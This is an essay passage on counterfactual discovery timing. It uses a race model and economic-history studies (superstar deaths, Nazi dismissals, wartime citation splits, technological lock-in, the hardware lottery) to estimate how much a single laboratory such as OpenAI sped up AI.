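A count of second discoverers has to rely on evidence from before the success, such as who was working on an approach, how much they were spending and what their rivals thought of it at the time. Later recollections are much less useful because once an idea has worked, many people remember expecting it to. This applies to both photocopying and the decision to build ever larger language models.

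## How far the loss of one group delays a discovery

How long a discovery would have been delayed without the winning group depends on how fast the remaining teams would have worked, and on whether the winner had been helping them, discouraging them or employing people they would otherwise have hired. We therefore could not work out the delay from even a complete list of the other people working on the problem. A simple model can separate these effects. Its figures are invented, so it shows how the delay depends on its causes but does not estimate the delay for any real laboratory.

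### A race between several teams

Suppose that several teams are after the same discovery and that each has a constant discovery rate. A rate of 0.2 a year amounts to a chance of about 1 in 1,800 on any given day. If one team's luck has no effect on another's, the rates add up. Let L be the rate of the laboratory we want to remove and R the combined rate of its rivals. The chance that nobody has made the discovery after t years is

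e^(−(R + L)t)

and the expected wait is

1 / (R + L)

With R at 0.3 and L at 0.2, the total is 0.5 and the expected wait is 2 years. If we remove the laboratory and change nothing else, the total falls to 0.3 and the expected wait rises to 3.33 years, a counterfactual delay of 1.33 years.

That average combines two kinds of history. In 60 per cent of cases a rival gets there first, so removing the laboratory changes nothing. In the other 40 per cent the laboratory wins, and its rivals would have needed another 3.33 years on average. (Forty per cent of 3.33 is 1.33, so the two calculations agree.) Once we know that the laboratory won, we should therefore expect a longer wait for a replacement than we would have beforehand. But some of that extra wait reflects the laboratory's luck, which is why we measure counterfactual delay by comparing expected dates.

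Constant rates are a crude assumption, since they imply that a team three years into a project is no closer to success than one that has just started. If we knew a rival had nearly finished, we should give it a much higher rate.

Usually we don't know how close the rivals were, which makes the expected delay longer. Suppose their combined rate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1 per year. The average is still 0.3, but without the laboratory the expected wait is now 6 years, the average of 2 years if the rivals are fast and 10 if they are slow. With the laboratory it is about 2.4 years, so the delay is about 3.6 years. An extra team is useful partly because everyone else may be slow, or may be trying an approach that will not work.

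### What the rivals would have done instead

So far the rivals have carried on as before when the laboratory disappears. In practice they would probably have hired some of the people it employed, and perhaps received some of its money. This is absorption. There is also stimulation, which happens when a laboratory's presence makes its rivals faster, for example because they build on its published results or spend more for fear of losing to it. If a is the share of the laboratory's rate that rivals would absorb, and s is the proportion by which its presence raised their own rates, then the combined rate without it is

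R₀ = R / (1 + s) + aL

and the delay is

D = 1 / R₀ − 1 / (R + L)

If rivals absorb half the laboratory's rate and its presence had not raised their own, R₀ is 0.4, the expected wait is 2.5 years and the delay is half a year. If rivals absorb none of the laboratory's rate and its presence had raised their combined rate from 0.2 to 0.3, R₀ is 0.2, the expected wait is five years and the delay is three years.

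The actual race was the same in both cases, with rivals at 0.3 and the laboratory at 0.2. Someone who knew every team's true rate could therefore still be unsure whether the laboratory brought the discovery forward by six months or by three years. The two effects can also cancel out. If the laboratory raised its rivals' rates by half, but they would have absorbed half of its rate in its absence, R₀ is again 0.3 and the delay is again 1.33 years.

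Either effect can also make the discovery come sooner without the laboratory. A famous laboratory may discourage others from entering its field, which makes s negative. Or it may make poor use of staff who would have achieved more elsewhere, which makes a greater than one. Suppose the laboratory's presence had lowered its rivals' combined rate by a tenth, from 0.333 to 0.3, and the rivals would have absorbed all of the laboratory's own rate in its absence. Then R₀ is 0.533, and the discovery would have come roughly six weeks earlier without the laboratory.

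### When the odds improve every year

Dafoe's argument about cheap computing suggests that discovery rates rise as the prerequisites become cheaper. We can model this by letting every team's discovery rate grow at the same rate g. Let f be the fraction of the total discovery rate that remains without the laboratory, after any absorption and loss of stimulation. In the simplest example, f is 0.6 because the total falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

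Now choose any point in the range of possible arrival dates, such as the date by which the discovery has a 50 per cent chance of having happened. Call it t₁ with the laboratory and t₂ without it. The chance of a discovery by a given date depends on the total rate added up over all the time until then, and for a growing rate this sum is proportional to e^(gt) − 1. The sums must be equal at t₁ and t₂, so

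f(e^(g·t₂) − 1) = e^(g·t₁) − 1, and since f is at most 1, e^(g·t₂) ≤ e^(g·t₁) / f

t₂ − t₁ ≤ ln(1/f) / g

Losing the laboratory sets the total rate back to what it was a short time earlier, and growth then makes up the difference. If rates double every year, g is about 0.69. With f at 0.6, every point in the distribution, and the average, moves by at most 0.74 years, or about nine months.

| What else changes without the laboratory | Rate that remains | Delay at constant rates | Longest possible delay if rates double yearly |
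|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 1.33 years | 9 months |
| Rivals absorb half its rate | 0.4 | 6 months | 4 months |
| Rivals lose a stimulus that had raised their rates by half | 0.2 | 3 years | 16 months |

The actual delay can be well below the maximum. If the rates start at 0.5 with the laboratory and 0.3 without it, and double every year, the date by which discovery is more likely than not moves by only about five months. This delay approaches nine months when the discovery is still remote at the start. The formula is of little use when growth is slow. If the rates double every ten years, it gives a maximum of more than seven years, but the average delay could not exceed 1.33 years, which is the average with no growth.

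The result supports the view that one laboratory hardly matters, but it assumes that the laboratory has no influence on g. That may be reasonable if the growth comes from cheaper chips that manufacturers would have produced anyway. It is much less reasonable if the growth comes from investors attracted by the laboratory's successes. Suppose a discovery becomes likely only when rates reach sixteen times their starting level, and rates double every year with the laboratory but every two years without it. Losing the laboratory then delays the discovery by about four years, and the delay would be longer for a more distant discovery. A laboratory that speeds up the growth of its whole field can therefore matter far more than one that adds a constant amount to it.

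### One discovery after another

Most technologies depend on a series of discoveries, and a delay in the first may or may not delay the last. At constant rates of discovery, delays add up. Suppose three discoveries must come in order, and each takes an average of 2 years with the laboratory and 3.33 years without it. The last then arrives after an average of 6 years with the laboratory and 10 years without it. If the laboratory contributed only to the first discovery, the average delay is 1.33 years for both the first and the last.

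If rates rise with the calendar, the delays do not accumulate. Without the laboratory, the total rate for every step on any date is what it would otherwise have been ln(1/f)/g years earlier. The whole series therefore runs late by at most that amount, however long it is. With f at 0.6 and rates that double every year, the last of the three discoveries is at most nine months late, just like the first. Teams reach each problem later but with better tools, so they solve it faster. Some delays disappear altogether. If the last step has to wait for a chip that nobody can make before 2030, its date is the same whether the previous step happened in 2027 or 2028.

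Delays are more likely to accumulate when each step provides the money or knowledge needed for the next. A company that funds its research with revenue from an early product, or learns from its customers, cannot make up for a delay just by waiting for cheaper equipment.

### Colleagues who lost a leading scientist

Applying the model to a real case requires values for a and s. Nobody can observe the same field with and without one of its teams, but death, dictatorship and war have removed researchers for reasons that had little to do with the progress of their work. Economists have compared the people these researchers left behind with similar people who lost nobody. Nearly all these comparisons concern the number of papers, their citations or their topics. Such measures can suggest the direction and rough strength of absorption and stimulation, but they do not include the date of any discovery.

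In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied how scientists' output changes when an eminent coauthor dies. From a list of 10,349 leading American life scientists, they picked 112 who had died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. On average, each had 47 coauthors on medical school faculties. The researchers matched these coauthors with similar scientists whose own eminent coauthors were still alive, then compared how the two groups' output changed.

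After the death, the coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8 per cent, with papers given more weight if they appeared in journals with more citations. The drop became clear only after three or four years and showed no sign of reversing. Grief would probably have caused a sharp fall followed by a gradual recovery instead.

The losses were largest, at 12.2 per cent, among the quarter of coauthors whose research topics were closest to those of the scientist who died. Neither working at the same institution nor the dead scientist's connections to grant review committees made a clear difference. Those connections would have mattered if the coauthors had mainly lost a powerful patron. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas, though they could not test every kind of patronage, such as influence over journal editors.

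Fabian Waldinger, another economist, studied a much larger loss. On 7 April 1933, the new Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2009), the draft of a later article, Waldinger calculated that by the end of 1934 German universities had lost 13.6 per cent of their physicists, 13.1 per cent of their chemists and 18.3 per cent of their mathematicians. Many were among the best in their fields, including Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. Because some departments lost a large part of their staff and others lost nobody, Waldinger could compare the scientists who remained in each.

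The published version, *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012), found no evidence that losing colleagues in the same department reduced a scientist's output, even when those colleagues were outstanding. Losing a coauthor of average quality did reduce productivity, by about 13 per cent in physics and 16.5 per cent in chemistry in the draft. The fall was limited to scientists who had published with the dismissed colleague in the previous four years.

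These results are evidence about s, the degree to which one group's presence speeds up others. It seems to be close to zero for people who only work nearby and moderate for close collaborators. If we make the rather bold assumption that rivals' discovery rates would fall by 8 per cent, as the American coauthors' output did, the rivals' rate in the model drops from 0.3 to 0.276 and the delay rises from 1.33 years to about 1.6. The effect is noticeable, but the delay is still much shorter than the three years that follow if a laboratory had raised its rivals' rates by half.

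These figures may be too low for a laboratory that never existed. The American scientists died at an average age of 57, after publishing about 140 papers each, and their coauthors could keep using what they had learned from them. Azoulay and colleagues say that a full account would have to include the benefits to the field while the scientist was alive, and that they can think of no experiment that would reveal them. But coauthors help one another on purpose, unlike rival companies, so a rival might gain less from a laboratory's existence than a collaborator would, or might even be better off without it.

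### Who takes over the work

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines how a field changes after its leader dies. It covers 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, and 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had been working. An algorithm found the other papers in each subfield by comparing articles' keywords and the words in their titles and abstracts. The study then compares these subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive.

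After the death, former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, but everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the papers, so the total rose by around 5 per cent, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, followed a similar pattern.

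Most of the growth came from people in other fields, and little from the dead scientist's direct competitors. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on different sources, and only papers that cited no earlier work from the subfield became more common. The number of papers by non-collaborators that eventually ranked in the top 1 per cent for citations rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the lowest quarter did not rise.

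Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the leading scientists had used money or editorial positions to keep outsiders away. Most of the newcomers entered fields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist, so the researchers think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge someone so eminent. After the loss, the leader's old collaborators could sometimes limit entry, for example when they could influence grants or publication.

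In the model's terms, s was below zero for non-collaborators but above zero for coauthors. If removing a laboratory raised its rivals' rates by 8.6 per cent and they absorbed nothing, the delay in the simplest example would fall from 1.33 years to about 1.1. Non-collaborators also wrote most of the papers, which is a good reason not to judge a laboratory's influence only by asking its former partners.

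The subfields may still have lost something. The economists excluded the dead scientists' own papers from the figures, both before and after the death, so newcomers made up for the drop in collaborators' papers but not necessarily for the loss of the scientists' own work. A similar number of papers may also contain different discoveries, and the change in sources suggests that some were different. The economists also warn against applying their results to fields such as particle physics, where research needs so much specialised equipment that only a few large teams can do it. Training the largest language models is closer to particle physics in this respect than to most of biology, so outsiders could not have moved in so easily.

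*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* studies an influx of researchers rather than a loss. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, many of them to the United States. Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians who worked on the same subjects as the newcomers with those who did not. Those whose work overlapped most with Soviet research became less productive. They were less likely to write an outstanding paper, and the weaker ones were more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing.

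The papers that the immigrants published in the United States roughly made up for this loss, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output had grown much. University posts and journal pages were limited, so one person's success partly displaced another's. If the reverse also holds, other people would take the posts of a group that disappeared and produce about as much, so a would be close to one. But paper counts are a poor measure of ideas here, because if journals print the same number of pages whatever happens, the counts will suggest complete absorption even when some discoveries are missing.

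The German dismissals are evidence that absorption can also fail. Universities could not fill most of the vacant posts immediately. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared the loss of scientists with bomb damage to research facilities during the Second World War. Losing 10 per cent of human capital (the scientists and their abilities) reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varies), and the effect persisted in the long run. Losing 10 per cent of physical capital reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and output later recovered.

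Germany lost more than the rest of the world did, however. In 1933 people in Britain and the United States set up organisations to find posts abroad for the dismissed scientists. Von Neumann continued his mathematical work outside Germany. When an institution closes, its members can take much of its rate of discovery with them if they are free to work elsewhere. Likewise, if OpenAI had never existed, its researchers would still have worked somewhere.

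Waldinger is cautious about applying his results to today's research, which he notes on the Impact of Social Sciences blog depends much more on expensive equipment. Where a single machine costs more than a department's salaries, the money for it may be as hard to replace as the people. In that case, researchers who joined a rival that had no additional computers for them might have sped up its work much less than they sped up their actual employer's.

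### When results stop crossing borders

A laboratory also affects others through what it publishes. The First World War made it harder for scientists to read one another's results, because it split them between the Allied countries and the Central Powers, led by Germany. Clancy notes that journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. Organisers cancelled international conferences or admitted only one side, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from the Central Powers as punishment for their part in the war.

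Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, examined papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. After 1914, the share of citations going to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85 per cent, relative to citations to work from home. Citations to enemy papers from before the war did not fall in the same way, so most scientists had probably not seen the new papers, rather than having read them and refused to cite them out of patriotism.

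The economists then compared scientists who had relied on the best research from the other side with those who had relied on the best research from home. American biochemists, for instance, had depended on foreign work more than American biologists had. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'. Scientists in the position of the biochemists also produced less work that led to a Nobel Prize nomination, and they introduced fewer new scientific terms of the kind that later turned up in patents. (One new term from the period, "magnetron", appeared in American patents 9,638 times.)

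War disrupts science in many other ways, but Iaria and colleagues did a good deal to rule these out as explanations. The scientists who relied on enemy research did not die in greater numbers. The results also held when the economists left out chemists, many of whom were developing weapons, and when they accounted for good and bad years in each field within each camp.

This is the strongest evidence for stimulation. A 30 per cent loss would cut the rivals' rate in the model from 0.3 to 0.21 and lengthen the delay to about 2.8 years. But the biochemists lost timely access to research from a whole group of countries, one of which had won more than 40 per cent of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry before the war. The absence of a single laboratory would do as much damage to its rivals only if it dominated its field to an extraordinary degree.

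The loss of one group might matter most if that group produced much of the very best work. Scientists who had relied on foreign papers in the top 1 per cent for citations suffered at least twice the loss of those who had relied on papers in the top 3 per cent. The most productive scientists also lost far more output than the rest. So a leading laboratory that publishes its methods may stimulate others' work much more than an average one does, but most of this effect disappears if it keeps them secret.

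The two camps also began to work on different things. Iaria and colleagues compared paper titles and found that similarity to titles from the enemy camp fell by half a standard deviation, relative to similarity to titles from home. According to Clancy, the gap widened each year until the war ended, then stopped growing but did not close. If both sides had been about to make most of the same discoveries, their topics should have stayed closer than they did.

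The war in Ukraine, a more recent case, shows how hard it is to separate the effect of lost contact from a war's other effects. In *War and Science in Ukraine*, Ganguli and Waldinger report that after the Russian invasion Ukrainian scientists produced about 10 per cent fewer papers and their collaborations with Russian scientists fell by more than 40 per cent. But the fighting also damaged 22 per cent of the top universities, and some of the most prolific researchers began to publish from institutions abroad, so the total effect does not give a single value for a or s.

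Soviet and American mathematicians were largely cut off from each other for much longer. In 1936 the Soviet authorities attacked Nikolai Luzin, a leading Moscow mathematician, partly for saving his best results for foreign journals. From then on his colleagues published almost entirely in Soviet journals and in Russian. Contact with the West remained limited and sometimes dangerous for most of the next half-century. By the late 1980s Americans were publishing about three times as many papers as Soviet mathematicians across all fields, but the ratio of Soviet to American papers was 1.4 in integral equations and only 0.06 in statistics.

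Borjas and Doran attribute much of this to a few individuals. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school of probability theory in Moscow from the 1930s, and his student Vladimir Arnold later founded a new branch of geometry. They argue that American mathematicians, without such a pair, did far less in these areas than expected for a community of their size. In the 1950s John Milnor and Raoul Bott did similar pioneering work in the United States on the topology of manifolds (the study of curved spaces of any dimension), and nobody in the Soviet Union replicated the research their students and collaborators produced.

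If that is right, a large and able community can go for decades without replacing a missing founder, which in the model means a very low R₀. But the two countries differed in more than their founders. The Soviet government provided less money for equipment, which held back computer science. A mathematician who had been in touch with Soviet colleagues since the 1960s also said that statistics was politically dangerous in the Soviet Union because it involved sensitive data. And publishing fewer papers on a subject doesn't mean that people had missed its main results.

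Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, told the *New York Times* in 1990 that he had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might be able to help. He then asked a Soviet visitor, whose colleagues had done a great deal of work on such problems. The case is striking, but people naturally remember the problems that only the other side had solved, and say less about those that both sides had solved independently.

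Clancy suggests that a fairer test would look for American discoveries comparable to those in the hundred most-cited Soviet papers that had not reached the West. The publication dates would show how many of these results Americans found independently, and how long it took them.

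## Whether early events fix the later path

Rivals who take the place of a missing laboratory might work just as quickly but build something different, much as American and Soviet mathematicians developed different subjects after they lost touch. How long the difference lasts depends on how hard it is to change course. If people can easily switch to whatever works best, early choices soon stop mattering. But sometimes each person who joins a path makes it more attractive to the next. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, gives the example of a railway, which gains more from a particular track width if more of the railways it connects to use it. A small early lead can then last for generations.

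### Arthur's model

The economist Brian Arthur showed that this can happen even when nobody makes a mistake. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983; the most cited version came out in 1989), he imagined two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an old one. Customers arrive one at a time, when their old machines wear out, and each picks A or B and keeps it. Half the customers, called R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, called S, prefer B, but both types also care how many people have already chosen each technology.

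| Customer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B |
| S | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters, and r and s are the value that each earlier adopter adds. Both values are positive if a technology improves with use, for example because engineers learn from experience. Economists call this increasing returns. Both values are negative if popularity raises costs, as when a country runs out of good sites for hydroelectric dams.

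With increasing returns, an S customer gives up B and chooses A once

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S) / s

and an R customer gives up A once

n_B − n_A > (a_R − b_R) / r

After either of these points everyone chooses the leader, whatever their own taste, and the lead can only grow.

Suppose, with invented figures, that every customer values their favourite technology 9.5 points above the other, and that each earlier adopter adds one point to a technology's value. A lead of ten adopters then outweighs any customer's preference. Suppose also that only the order of arrival varies among ten R customers, who favour A, and ten S customers, who favour B. If the R customers come first, all twenty choose A. If the S customers come first, all twenty choose B. If the two types alternate, the market splits evenly.

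When the order is random, the lead goes up or down by one with equal probability, like the winnings of a gambler betting on coin tosses. It takes 100 customers on average for one technology to get ten ahead. The chance that A wins is

(x + L_B) / (L_A + L_B)

where x is A's current lead, L_A is the lead A needs for victory and L_B is the lead B needs. At the start this is 50 per cent, and if A gets five ahead it rises to 75 per cent. Merit changes the odds too. If A's supporters are so attached to it that B needs a lead of 30 to win them over, A starts with a 75 per cent chance, but B still wins one time in four.

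Arthur found that early accidents average out with constant or diminishing returns, and in his example each technology ends up with half the market. With increasing returns, the winner may serve people less well than its rival would have with the same development. A small subsidy for the loser no longer helps once everyone has moved to the winner. Historians also can't treat a technology's win as evidence that it was better.

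The model leaves out several things that matter for AI. Arthur assumed that nobody owned either technology or set its price. The owner of a promising latecomer could sell it at a loss until it caught up, as AI companies with rich backers can. Arthur also acknowledged that both technologies may survive if the benefits of wider use level off. But he thought people's expectations would usually make lock-in more likely, since customers who expect one technology to win will choose it and so help it win.

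### Pólya's urn

An urn named after the mathematician George Pólya shows the effect of early luck more simply. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats. What share of the balls will be red in the end?

The probability of any particular sequence of n draws with k reds is k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, whatever order they come in. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the probability of getting exactly k reds is

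1 / (n + 1)

for every k from 0 to n. After 99 draws, for example, each of the hundred possible counts of red has a 1 per cent chance. In the long run the share of red settles down, but it can settle anywhere, and every value between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely. Someone who watched a single run might see red hold steady at 80 per cent for thousands of draws and conclude that there was something special about red.

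The early draws affect the final share most. The first one moves the leading colour from 50 to 67 per cent, while the hundredth moves the share by less than one percentage point. Each draw also matters less when the urn starts with more balls. With ten of each colour at the start, the final share of red falls between 30 and 70 per cent more than nine times in ten. A newcomer to a field with many researchers and well-established methods is similar to someone drawing from the fuller urn.

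Neither colour ever disappears from this urn, so it shows path dependence without the complete takeover in Arthur's model. A takeover happens only if the leading colour's chance of being drawn exceeds its share of the balls. If each colour's chance is proportional to the square of its share, for instance, a colour with 60 per cent of the balls has a 69 per cent chance of gaining the next one, and eventually one colour makes up nearly the whole urn. Arthur and his colleagues studied urns with rules of this general kind, as Kenneth Arrow notes in his foreword to Arthur's book.

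### Keyboards and reactors

In 1985 the economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the most famous supposed case of lock-in. Arthur had told much the same story. Many early typewriters had their keys in alphabetical order, which made the mechanism jam. In 1873 Christopher Sholes rearranged the letters so that the typing bars came up from different directions in most words, and the Remington sewing-machine factory made about 1,000 of the machines. Typists then learned QWERTY because offices had it, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it. Later machines did not jam in the same way, but the layout stayed. David cited US Navy tests from the 1940s suggesting that a rival layout patented by August Dvorak would repay the cost of retraining a typist within ten days.

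If so, employers had been passing up easy money for forty years. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted this, and in 1990 they reported that the Navy's tests had serious flaws and that Dvorak himself had probably run them. In a more careful government study in 1956, ten typists retrained on his keyboard needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, just to regain their old speed. After that, they improved less with further training than a group who had stayed with QWERTY. The Dvorak layout may still be slightly better, but David's best-known example doesn't show that the market locked in a much worse product.

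Liebowitz and Margolis later distinguished three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early event decides the outcome but does no harm. Arthur's example of clocks fits this degree. Some early clocks, such as the Uccello clock of 1433 in Florence cathedral, had hands that turned anticlockwise, but that convention died out after about 1550. In the second, people choose sensibly given what they know, but come to regret it once changing has become expensive. Arthur thought this was the most common kind of lock-in, and gave the narrow gauge of British railways as an example. In the third, people end up with the worse option even though a better one was available and they could have known it was worth choosing. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are common but doubt that the third often happens, because somebody can usually make money by correcting the error.

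They are probably right that proven cases of the third degree are rare. Economists care about such cases because they bear on whether markets fail, but AI could have looked different without OpenAI even if its history isn't one of them. If OpenAI's early choices led everyone to one of two equally good designs, those choices changed the form of AI even though nobody is worse off.

Their other main example is the video recorder. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, written for researchers who build simulations, lists VHS among the inferior technologies that markets have locked in. But Sony's Betamax went on sale first and had the early lead. According to Liebowitz and Margolis, VHS overtook it because a VHS tape could hold a whole film. An early lead evidently does not always last, even when people want the same system as their neighbours.

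In 1990 the economist Robin Cowan described a more convincing case, the nuclear reactor. In the early 1950s nobody knew which design would generate the cheapest electricity. Engineers could cool a reactor with ordinary water (light water), heavy water or gas. The US Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines and backed light water. When the American government then wanted a civilian power station quickly, light water was the design its engineers knew best, and each plant they built added to that experience. France began with gas-cooled reactors but changed to light water around 1970.

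Here we can identify the early customer, the Navy, and the experience that its orders paid for. It is less clear that the alternatives were better, since none of them was developed as much. The lock-in was also incomplete, because Canada kept its heavy-water reactors and Britain went on building gas-cooled ones. The Navy probably affected the timing as well as the design, by paying for work that electricity companies would have been slow to fund.

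### The same songs in eight worlds

The weakness of all these cases is that each market developed only once. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) avoided this by creating a market that could be run several times. The study recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars and then download it.

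Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The sociologists divided the others at random into eight "worlds" and also showed them how many people in their own world had already downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in each world. The eight worlds were therefore eight histories with the same songs, starting point and kind of audience. The sociologists measured each song's quality by the choices of the participants who could not see download counts.

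Salganik and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw a single list with the most popular song at the top, which made other people's choices much harder to ignore.

In both experiments, popular songs were more popular and unpopular ones less popular in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. Which songs became popular also varied more between worlds than it ordinarily would between two crowds. The sociologists averaged the difference in a song's share of downloads over every pair of worlds, and the result was larger than the difference between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

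The experiment by Salganik and colleagues is much better evidence of path dependence than any story about a keyboard, because it includes alternative histories that we normally can't observe. As they point out, it probably understates the effect in real markets, because their participants had no advertising, reviews or friends to influence them. However, a song is free to try and its quality is a matter of taste. A business choosing software can test whether it works, which ought to make luck less important.

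In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the popularity figures so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Most songs' false popularity became real over time, but the best songs eventually recovered. A product that is clearly better than its rivals can overcome a bad start, while one that is only slightly better may not.

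If AI products are like these songs, a world without OpenAI might have a different favourite chatbot with a different manner. The experiments don't show whether such a world would have chatbots at all, because every world in the experiments started with the songs already made.

### The hardware lottery

Lock-in can also affect research methods, before there is any product to sell. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available computers and software, whether or not they are better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks.

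Dafoe blamed the high cost of computing for the long wait before neural networks became useful, and Hooker adds that the available computers were the wrong kind. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each connection in a network should change, in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 they had combined it with the kind of network that later proved good at recognising images. But the processors in ordinary computers handled one instruction at a time and repeatedly fetched data from memory, so they were very slow at the huge numbers of simple multiplications that a deep network needs. Several groups built special computers for AI in the 1980s and 1990s, but many suited logic programs better than neural networks, and none found enough customers to survive.

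The solution came from video games. Manufacturers had developed graphics processors to draw images, which also requires many simple calculations at once, and in the 2000s researchers began to train neural networks on them. Hooker notes that in 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and that a year later another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

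In this case an accident affected the date. The chips might have come later without millions of people who wanted better games, because neural networks alone had not provided a large enough market. But the delay would probably have been limited, since Google's team had managed the task without graphics processors, though at much greater expense, and ordinary computing was getting cheaper every year.

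Hooker worries that the winners of this lottery will now keep winning. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have paying users. She cites capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision, which ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for standard neural networks. Capsule networks might have failed anyway, and Hooker admits it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

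Software can have the same effect. Until the 1990s most AI researchers used the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suited systems built from logical rules and made neural networks awkward to write. Now, as Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) point out in *Should attention be all we need?*, neural networks have the advantage of free, well-made tools such as TensorFlow and PyTorch and a large community of people who know how to get them to work. Someone who tries a different approach has to build the tools and learn the tricks almost from nothing, and will probably get worse results at first.

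They see the spread of transformers from language to images as part of the same pattern. Transformers beat the older convolutional networks at recognising images, but the older networks became competitive again on large collections of images after other researchers gave them some of the same engineering improvements. At least part of the transformer's advantage had come from the effort people put into it.

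*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for transformers could push aside methods such as text diffusion, which might be better in the long run, but it also notes that a good fit with existing hardware can speed up progress. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can also influence hardware by writing programs for chips that do not exist yet, which gives manufacturers a reason to make them.

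Mabrok (2026) makes the boldest version of this argument in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*. He compares science to a walker in fog who always steps downhill and so ends up in the nearest valley, which may not be the deepest. He argues that habits of thought, mathematical tools and the rewards for publishing familiar kinds of work make it hard to climb out, and that much better theories almost certainly exist in other valleys. He may be right, but he relies on analogy and selected cases, and one of these seems to count against him. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a theory of how wings produce lift in 1894, and leading physicists at Cambridge dismissed it. German engineers developed a similar theory because it helped them design aircraft, and the British eventually accepted it too, so prejudice only delayed the idea in Britain.

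### Lock-in or scale?

One reply to Hooker is that neural networks and transformers spread because they scale, meaning that they keep improving with more data and computing power. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in 2019 that methods of this kind have repeatedly beaten more ingenious ones. Neural networks also replaced rule-based systems that had better software and more supporters, and transformers replaced the recurrent networks that most language researchers had been using. If early leads were as hard to overcome as they are in Arthur's model, neither replacement should have happened.

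This is a strong point, but it does not rule out the hardware lottery, because whether a method scales depends partly on the machine. Transformers can process all the words in a passage at once during training, whereas recurrent networks must process them in order. This helps greatly on a graphics processor and much less on a computer that does one thing at a time. Hooker also doubted in 2020 that ever larger networks would keep bringing worthwhile gains. Language models have since grown far beyond GPT-3 and improved enormously, which counts against her doubt but doesn't show how an alternative would have done with the same investment.

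A better test would have equally skilled teams spend equal time improving each rival method, then train each one with several different amounts of computing power. If transformers pulled further ahead as computing power increased, that would support the argument from scale. If the gap closed once the rivals had received as much work, as it did with convolutional networks, lock-in would be the better explanation.

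Researchers would also need to compare the number of calculations, not just the cost. If a rival method learned as much per calculation as a transformer but cost ten times as much to run on existing chips, its problem would be the hardware. Agreement between companies that use different chips is weaker evidence than it seems, because Google's own AI chips and ordinary graphics processors are both good at the same kind of multiplication. Fishman and Hancox-Li conclude that the only way to know whether another approach would work better is to invest as much time and energy in it as has gone into transformers. Nobody has done so, and the largest models are now so expensive that nobody is likely to do it only to answer this question.

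### What lock-in means for dates

Lock-in mainly affects the form AI takes. However hard it is to switch paths afterwards, the choice of path changes when AI arrives only if the other path would have led to equally useful machines faster or slower.

We can estimate the size of the effect when computing costs are what holds a technology back. If the cost of computing halves every T years and another method needs c times as much of it to reach the same milestone, that method gets there later by

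T × log₂(c) years

Suppose T is two years. A method that needs twice as much computing arrives two years later, and one that needs ten times as much arrives between six and seven years later. A method that needs half as much arrives two years sooner, which would make the path people actually took the slower one. This assumes that the other method can reach the milestone at all and that people spend the same amount on it.

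Most of the lock-in that Hooker describes was in place before OpenAI existed, so without OpenAI, other laboratories would almost certainly have kept using the same chips and the same general method. Laboratories still had to decide what to build with them, including how large a language model to train and whether to let the public talk to it. If OpenAI's choices became standard, it could have had a lasting influence on the form of AI, but it made the technology arrive sooner only if its rivals, making their own choices, would have taken longer to develop it.

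## How reliable judgments about alternative histories are

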